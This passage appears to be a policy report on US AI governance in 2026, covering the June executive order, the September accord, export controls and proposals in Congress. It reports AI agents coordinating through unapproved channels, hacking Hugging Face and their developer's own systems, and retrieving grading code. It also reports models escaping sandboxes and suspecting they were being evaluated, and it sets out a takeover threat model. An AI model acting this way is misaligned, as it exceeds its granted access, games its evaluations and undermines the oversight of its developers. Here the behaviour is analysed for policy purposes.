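These differences have had limited effect. Trump announced on 25 September that Bessent would not become his AI czar, saying he preferred to keep him at the Treasury (The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026)). The job went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Scott Kupor, the task force's co-chair, told Curi that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win. Officials probably do agree about the race and about a mandatory slowdown, which neither Bessent nor Wiles appears to have supported, but they differ more on how dangerous AI is.

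### How the message changed

In 2025 Vance was more open about loss of control than Trump later was. That May, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance acknowledged that the danger could be real, but said he didn't know whether the government could pause, because China might not pause as well.

By June 2026 more capable models had made hacking an urgent concern, and the government had briefly forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Trump's outright denials of takeover risk came in September, when the companies themselves were asking for a slowdown. Gold (2026) writes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with Xi Jinping. Trump signed the September accord four days after her article appeared.

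The government has since gone further on particular risks. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography after their models found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. Part of the government was asking companies to pause one kind of AI research while the president opposed slowing the industry. The request concerned codebreaking and included no acknowledgment of a takeover risk.

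### What happened at Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence about AI systems escaping control comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which METR published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

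According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026), five agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Bessent told CNBC that it was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management". In November, California sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. Anthropic's models also escaped that summer. The company disclosed that they had reached the public internet during hacking tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission, Xinhua reports.

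This was a temporary loss of control. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face or OpenAI, but hundreds of them did so together after the measures meant to separate them had failed. OpenAI had asked them to hack, however, so the incident is less alarming than if an agent answering customers' questions had done the same.

To take over, AI systems would have to be able to seize something important, pursue aims that people oppose, get an opportunity to act, and then keep people from taking back control.

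| Condition for a takeover | What the incident shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Hundreds of agents working together can break into a technology company | Whether they could hold a large network against determined defenders |
| Opposed aims | Agents will cross clear limits to learn how a test is scored | Whether they would pursue such aims beyond a single task |
| Opportunity | The isolation failed | Whether better isolation would contain stronger models |
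| People cannot regain control | OpenAI could still stop the work | Whether it could have stopped agents that had spread widely |

The incident therefore shows that AI agents can do things their developers did not ask for, but it does not refute Trump's statement that AI will not take over the world, because the last condition was not met and the agents' known aims were narrow. It is useful as evidence mainly because it provides partial real examples of the first three conditions, which used to be theoretical.

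### Whether tests would give enough warning

Someone who accepts all this could still expect developers to notice and correct dangerous behaviour before models become strong enough for it to matter. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic tested several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

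The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so the improvement from 39% to 3.1% could partly reflect better recognition of tests.

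Because the model suspected a test, evaluators can no longer assume that it would behave equally well elsewhere, though it may. The finding does not show that the suspicion caused the good behaviour, but Anthropic says such suspicions make real-world behaviour harder to predict. This weakens both the assurance that companies can offer about takeover and the case for any law that relies on pre-release tests.

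### What experts think the chances are

The largest survey of researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent saw a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

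These numbers are rough. The median rose to 10% when the question was specifically about people failing to control advanced AI. The two medians are inconsistent, because one route to disaster cannot be more likely than disaster by any route, though different groups of respondents answered the two questions. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and people who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects. The survey also predates the agents of 2026 and most of the recent work on controlling them.

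Individual estimates made in September 2026 are no firmer. Constantin reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade "not unreasonable". Constantin and Pringle give conflicting accounts of an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Constantin reports it as more than 10% within a decade, and Pringle as a low chance of at most 10%.

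The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a lasting loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also found that experts disagree widely about how likely such an outcome is, and gave no single estimate. Some of this may be out of date, since the report appeared five months before the Hugging Face attack.

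None of this shows that the true risk is 5% or 10%, but it leaves no basis for being certain that the risk is zero. Officials could accept a 5% risk and still oppose a slowdown because they think losing the lead to China would be worse. They would then have to defend that comparison, and calling the danger a hoax lets them avoid doing so.

### The sceptics' best case

Huang, the best-known sceptic in the industry, is more careful than Trump. Scribner reports that he considers predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science", but that he praised Coxon's "great courage" and thought companies should pause or pace their work if they feel out of control. He also said the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety.

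He has a point about science, because no experiment has measured the chance of a takeover and many estimates come with no calculation, though researchers can measure how often a model breaks out of a sandbox. The choice between safety and faster development may also be a false one. Better models can help find software faults and monitor other models, so a general slowdown would also delay some safety tools. How much better models improve safety depends on whether companies apply the new abilities to safety as quickly as they use them to build stronger agents.

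The fullest version of the sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They distinguish what a model can do in a laboratory from what organisations let it do. In medicine, power grids and other dangerous work, adoption is slow because people demand proof of reliability. They argue that a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would first have failed in less important jobs, so organisations would not have given it more important ones.

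Narayanan and Kapoor also think that intelligence matters less than power, meaning the ability to change the world. Defenders will have AI too, and engineers can limit what a system can access, monitor its behaviour and add ways to shut it off. None of this requires perfectly aligned models. They therefore favour making society more resilient, such as by improving cybersecurity, over drastic restrictions based on speculative risks.

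This argument is much better than calling the danger a hoax, and events so far are consistent with its most important prediction, since people have regained control after each known incident. But the events of 2026 have exposed two weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI gets power mainly when people grant it, whereas OpenAI's agents took access nobody had given them. Slow adoption also does not protect the frontier laboratories, which are using AI to build AI as fast as they can and would be a likely place for any takeover to begin.

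Sceptics can also point out how many things would have to go wrong. If each of the four conditions in the table had a 30% chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be only 0.8%. But the conditions are probably connected. A system capable enough to seize an important network would also be better at finding opportunities and harder to dislodge. If meeting the first condition raised the chance of each of the others to 70%, the chance of all four would be about 10%. In this invented example, two people could agree on the chance of the first condition and still differ more than tenfold on the chance of all four.

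### Who gains from alarm and who gains from speed

A few days before his call with Trump, Huang suggested that fear can be good for business, saying of the cybersecurity industry, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem." Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, criticises tech executives from the left, arguing that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and military AI while the executives become very rich.

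The people giving the warnings do have interests. A reputation for building something dangerously powerful can attract customers and investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his essay. But some warnings went against those interests. Coxon resigned, and Altman said he would delay OpenAI's share sale until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, NPR reports, though a delay can also have financial advantages. American technology shares fell on the first trading day after Amodei's essay.

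The people who dismiss the warnings have at least as much at stake. Nvidia sells the chips for the data centres that a slowdown might make unnecessary, and its shares fell 3.4% that day. Sacks is a technology investor. Michael had led the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic, which he wanted to supply AI "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". The Pentagon and Anthropic were in court when he dismissed Coxon's warning. Trump calls data centres "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and has tied his economic policy to building them.

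Amodei and Huang both have a financial interest in this debate, which is a reason to check their claims against someone else's evidence but not enough to discredit them. METR and the UK AI Security Institute sell neither chips nor models. They still have interests of their own, because people fund them out of concern about AI and they depend on companies for access. But they publish findings that others can challenge, including some that support the sceptics, such as METR's conclusion that the Hugging Face agents were mainly trying to find out how they were being scored.

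## What the government uses instead: voluntary review, self-policing and case-by-case powers

The Trump administration opposes a general limit on the pace of AI development, but it asks frontier developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Six companies have also promised the administration audits and board oversight. Officials have intervened against particular models, companies and lines of research, sometimes through legally binding action.

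### The June order, stage by stage

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is mostly about defending computer networks. It directs agencies to strengthen their own systems and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share the work of finding and repairing software flaws. Section 3 extends this approach to new AI models and is meant to give defenders a head start on attackers.

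The review has four stages:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
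4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can secure important systems.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than that. If the partners had a model for six weeks, the government could see it about ten weeks before the public did. Some accounts instead count the 30 days back from public release. One is *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a client note from the law firm Fenwick (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues), which warns that the 30 days could delay businesses' access to new capabilities.

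Every stage that involves a developer is voluntary. Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That limit applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so officials could still use export-control law against a model, and they did so that same month.

Even when a company takes part, the order gives the government no power to block a release. If a test revealed an alarming ability on the thirtieth day, officials could only ask the company to wait. The threshold also measures only hacking ability. A model that was excellent at automating AI research or deceiving its developers would not be covered unless it was also skilled at hacking, though the most capable models usually are.

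### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

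One official said that David Sacks, who no longer worked at the White House, had called the president that morning and "derailed" the order. The news site Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied against the order and found allies at the National Economic Council and in Vice President Vance's office. OpenAI supported the order.

According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, a leaked draft was already voluntary and contained the disclaimer now in section 3(c). Sacks reportedly worried that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead. The review could become a requirement in practice, because large customers might start to insist on it and a company that skipped it would look reckless if its model then caused damage.

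Frazier and Rozenshtein reply that if the order were cancelled, officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. They quote Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called that alternative "opaque and essentially lawless".

Trump signed the order 12 days after the cancelled ceremony, with the review period cut from 90 days to 30 (Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)). The shorter period would shrink the American lead by less. If the lead in released models is 7.5 months, a 90-day wait would leave about 4.5 months and a 30-day wait about 6.5. A fixed delay before every release pushes a company's whole schedule back once, so the loss does not grow with each new model. The real loss would probably be smaller, because companies can run their own tests during the wait, and their lead in unreleased models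 need not shrink.

The shorter review period also made the government's job more manageable. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would be examining six models at once under 90-day reviews, but only two under 30-day reviews. However, testers get a third of the time with each model.

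### Which models the government has seen

Government testing began before the order. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department signed agreements that let its testing centre, CAISI, examine frontier laboratories' models before release. In June, officials worked with Anthropic on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but only after forcing both off the market. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). On 21 July, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

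This all happened before the new review framework existed. The order had given agencies until about 1 August to design it, but on 4 August they were still discussing a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. By October, Curi was reporting that the reviews had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Neither Curi nor Forlini mentions a review of a model from Meta or xAI.

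The White House decided to keep the framework secret from everyone except companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

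The government has good reason to keep the test itself secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. Neither reason applies to the procedure, such as how long a review takes or what officials do when a model worries them. The government could also publish some results, as CAISI did for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 without revealing its private test.

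### Four promises in the September accord

Trump published the accord of 29 September as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*), using his preferred name for AI, but it is also known as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". He signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Amazon released its own model two months later.

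Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four steps each company promised to take. The accord gave no dates for them. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) lists the deadlines below, which the administration and the companies agreed on at a meeting on 3 December.

| Promise | Deadline |
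|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any faults | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent assessments by an outside auditor or evaluator | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
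| An independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord covers more than the June order. It applies during training as well as after release, and it includes alignment, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face during a test, so such controls could catch a similar attack before it left the laboratory.

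The companies largely determine how much the controls achieve. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company writes its own minimum standards and hires its own auditor, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the four promises require the company to make sure it is fixed, but not to stop training or delay a release.

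The companies had also promised or begun some of these steps before they signed (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic, for example, had already committed to hosting outside evaluators. The accord may change more at xAI, because Musk supported Amodei's essay without any reported commitment by his company. As of early December, the accord had mainly produced a timetable.

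### What "morally binding" means in practice

Trump calls the accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson, who announced it with him, described it as a statement of principles with voluntary commitments (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

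A company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, which matters to companies that want government contracts or export licences. If it announced an audit and then skipped it, customers or investors might also be able to sue the company for misleading them. Trump said the companies are "really going to be policing each other" because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong.

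He also justified relying on them by saying that AI models are so complex that outsiders find it very hard to get into them. Engineers know their own systems best, but their knowledge helps only if managers act on it. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face attack. The promised board committees could make this less likely by letting internal teams and auditors report to someone above the executives who set launch dates.

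Opinions of the accord depend largely on what people compare it with. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions open. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society wants regulation and strong legal liability, and thinks the race between developers has to change.

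According to Pascal, the accord's biggest weakness as a substitute for a mandatory slowdown is that it leaves competition between the companies unchanged. A company whose auditor recommended a three-month delay would still lose customers to the other five. The text allows for the four steps to be put into law later, but such a law would regulate how companies supervise their models without limiting how fast they build them.

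### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the accord, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its three vice chairs, whom some reports call co-chairs, are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

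The Super Intelligence Force must keep the United States leading the world in AI, protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due about 1 February 2027.

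The task force is unlikely to recommend a mandatory slowdown. Kupor told Curi that Trump had ordered its members not to let anything hold up innovation. Ferguson and Michael are wary of new regulation, though Bessent is more open to oversight. Kupor suggested that the task force might recommend dividing AI regulation among existing agencies. Banking regulators could then deal with AI in banks and energy regulators with AI in the power grid, but the pace of frontier development is not specific to any one industry and could easily be left without a responsible agency.

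The task force's most concrete public step in its first two months was a meeting on 3 December, where the vice chairs and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, met representatives of all six companies. In a statement that day, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House also tried to calm fears about encryption by saying that recent discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The accord's last deadlines fall on 31 January, so the task force will have almost no time to see whether the auditors and board committees do their jobs before it advises the president.

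### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The government's most forceful known intervention against a frontier model came in June 2026, when it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of fears about hacking. The controls effectively took both models off the market for a couple of weeks. Anthropic was able to make them available after working with officials to strengthen their security.

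Export controls do not normally stop sales to Americans, but a company that serves customers over the internet cannot easily be sure where they all are or who they work for. This is probably why the export restriction kept everyone from using the models.

The action shows that the government can delay a frontier model quickly without a new law. But because it restricted only one company, Anthropic's rivals could keep selling and training throughout, which put Anthropic at the disadvantage that makes companies reluctant to slow down alone. Export law is also poorly suited to dangers that arise before a model reaches any customer, as the Hugging Face attack did a few weeks later.

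### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon over the limits it wanted on military use of its models. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger government systems.

The Pentagon made two designations, each under a separate law, and Anthropic challenged both. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), a federal court in California ruled in August that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. Amodei signed the accord with Trump four days later. On 13 October, according to The Next Web, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

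The designation restricts Anthropic's government business but does not limit what it can build or sell to others. It matters for a slowdown mainly because the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Developers need that ability to correct or switch off a model that misbehaves. If government buyers count it against a supplier, companies that want military contracts have a reason to give up some control over their models.

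### The NSA and codebreaking research

The NSA's request to OpenAI and Anthropic comes closest to a slowdown, because it concerned research rather than a finished product. The agency asked the companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the request was weeks old when the New York Times reported it on 3 December, and neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed it.

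*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the matter began in the summer, when at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, told the government that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

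No report mentions a legal order behind the request or an end date for the pause. The companies may have complied because they shared the agency's worry, or because they knew what the government had done to Anthropic in June. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of them paused. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some encryption. They said they had restricted access to the findings, but they announced no pause.

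In this case, competition with China was an argument for restraint. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption. The same reasoning applies to frontier models to the extent that Chinese companies copy American ones. The case for restraint is stronger in cryptography because a single discovery could expose American secrets as well as Chinese ones, and because better encryption already exists and people mainly need time to install it.

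VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and that this resembles a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models, the companies or the legal powers involved, so outsiders cannot check the claim, but it is consistent with what happened in June. If he is right, the review that the June order describes as voluntary is partly compulsory in practice. Sacks feared that the order would lead to compulsory review, but officials seem to have imposed it without any published rule.

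### How this differs from a general rule

The main advantage of case-by-case powers is that officials can respond to dangers that no law covers. A statute passed in 2025 might well have covered biological weapons but missed sudden progress in codebreaking. Targeted action also leaves most AI development alone, so it does little to reduce the American lead. Even VandeHei, who talks of a secret regime, calls the government's handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking".

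The approach is much less predictable for the companies. A laboratory planning its next model cannot look up what would make the government step in or how long a delay would last. Nor can it rely on the president's announced plans, as executives travelling to the May signing discovered. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that businesses may hesitate to use the latest models if they don't know whether anyone has made them safe. That would slow AI adoption, which the administration especially wants to speed up.

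Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether officials treat companies equally. Both of the publicly known compulsory actions were against Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Pentagon but had also built some of the most capable models. A published threshold would let a court or a competitor see whether another company's model had reached it without facing action. Without one, a company that suspects retaliation has to prove it from officials' words and behaviour. Anthropic did so in California, but only after months in court.

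The powers also cover less of AI development than a general rule could. The government has used compulsion only against released models and a supplier to the state. It has only asked companies to stop a line of research, and it has left them to supervise training. The known delays, a couple of weeks in June and a review of up to 30 days, are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, and they did not apply to the whole industry at once.

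In principle, officials could stretch their existing powers into a general rule by placing export controls on every new frontier model and issuing licences only after a safety test. Section 3(c) would not prevent this, because the authority would come from another law. But the controls would apply mainly at release, and companies would probably challenge them in court.

Such a step is most likely after a disaster. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without an orderly process, the White House would respond to a serious AI attack with whatever it could put together under intense political pressure, which they called "a recipe for overreach". The classified test and the review framework have since made the government better prepared, at least for hacking. It still has no public plan for a loss of control during training.

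## Congress, the states and the voters

Congress could impose a slowdown against the president's wishes, but overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. States can also regulate AI companies, unless Congress or the courts stop them. In November 2026 voters gave Democrats control of the House and Senate starting in January, which makes binding safety rules more likely. A legal limit on the pace of development remains unlikely, because most proposals in Congress concern how companies test, release or shut down models rather than how fast they build them.

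### Johnson's case against an emergency moratorium

House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that China would overtake the United States, and in doing so also argued against haste. *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (Womack, 2026) quotes him as saying that the country had to resist Congress "imposing some sort of emergency moratorium". He wanted the heads of the AI companies to meet policymakers instead, probably at the White House, and "go in a big room, close the door and sort this out".

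His objection to haste is reasonable, because a law that Congress wrote in a few days might define frontier models badly, and correcting it could take years. That is a reason to draft the law carefully rather than let the companies set the pace of development. Senators had also been preparing AI legislation since before their August recess. Trump met the executives on 29 September, and the result was the voluntary September accord.

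Johnson's influence over which bills reach a vote will end in January, when Democrats take over the House.

### What the main proposals would require

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-of-care bill | Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Companies must design advanced models to prevent catastrophes; the government can block unsafe releases | Talks stalled in September without an agreed text |
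| AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Developers must be able to slow or shut down their systems, and officials can order them to do so | Introduced on 23 July; not law |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Senator Chris Van Hollen (Democrat) | AI may not improve itself in ways that could let it escape human control | Part of a plan he published in November |
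| Halt to data-centre construction | Senator Bernie Sanders (independent) and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | No new AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards | Announced in March; not law |

The duty-of-care bill had the most powerful sponsors, since Thune led the Senate's Republican majority and Cruz chaired its Commerce Committee. On 11 September, Rozen (2026) revealed the talks in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking such steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court,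 and that the bill would override state AI laws.

The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, which would leave out loss of control over AI. Both senators said on 29 September that no committee would act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

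This bill could have slowed development indirectly. Blocking a release does not stop a company from training its next model, but the duty would also apply to design. If courts decided that design includes training, a company that rushed its safety work to keep up with a rival could be breaking the law. The effect would depend on wording that the senators never published.

The Kill Switch Act is the only one of these proposals that explicitly mentions ordering a slowdown, but the order would slow a particular system that is already running, and its developer could go on building others. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the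 director of national intelligence, could order a company to use these controls on a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the bill would let officials intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. That seems to describe the attack well. But a shutdown order works only while the developer still controls every copy, so it would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, or about agents that have copied themselves elsewhere.

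A ban on recursive self-improvement would affect the pace of development most directly. It is narrower than the prohibition on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2025, because companies could still build more capable models by other means. Van Hollen wants to prohibit self-improvement that could allow AI agents to evade shutdown mechanisms and other human controls, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). John Hickenlooper, also a Democrat, was more cautious and asked the party to "consider" a ban in a letter published on 19 November (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

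How much a ban slowed companies down would depend on how Congress defined self-improvement. A ban on self-improvement without human involvement would leave most work at Google DeepMind legal, because people still take part in most code changes there. A company could also comply by having an employee approve each step. A ban on any use of AI to build AI would be drastic, because developers already rely on AI to write code. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between rounds of self-improvement lies between these extremes.

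Sanders has gone furthest in public, arguing in a Fox News opinion article that the country must "hit the pause button on AI". His bill would not pause AI immediately, because existing data centres would keep running.

Other members of Congress have focused on testing and lawsuits. In September 2025 Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing of advanced models by the Energy Department. A year later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

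Even the main advocacy groups asked for less than a slowdown. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), a coalition including the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports said advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The coalition asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. It called these measures a minimum and did not include a limit on the pace of development.

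### What California and New York require

California and New York have passed the best-known state laws on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty of large developers | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | Publish and follow a similar plan |
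| Deadline for reporting serious safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as Biden's 2023 order. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

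Under either law, a developer can train models as quickly as it likes if it publishes its plan, follows it and reports incidents on time. The fines are small for companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

SB 53 can still give legal force to a company's own promise to slow down. If a developer's published plan says that it will stop training when a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability, the developer has to stop. But it can change the plan if it publishes the new version and explains why. Under SB 53, other companies can therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

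A state could go further and pass its own law limiting the pace of AI development. California would have the most influence, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. A company could move its training to another state, but it could not easily give up its Californian customers. The federal government would almost certainly challenge such a law in court.

States can also act through lawsuits. If California wins its case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, a court could order the company to change how it tests its models. The order would not apply to other AI companies.

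### The attempt to override state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome.

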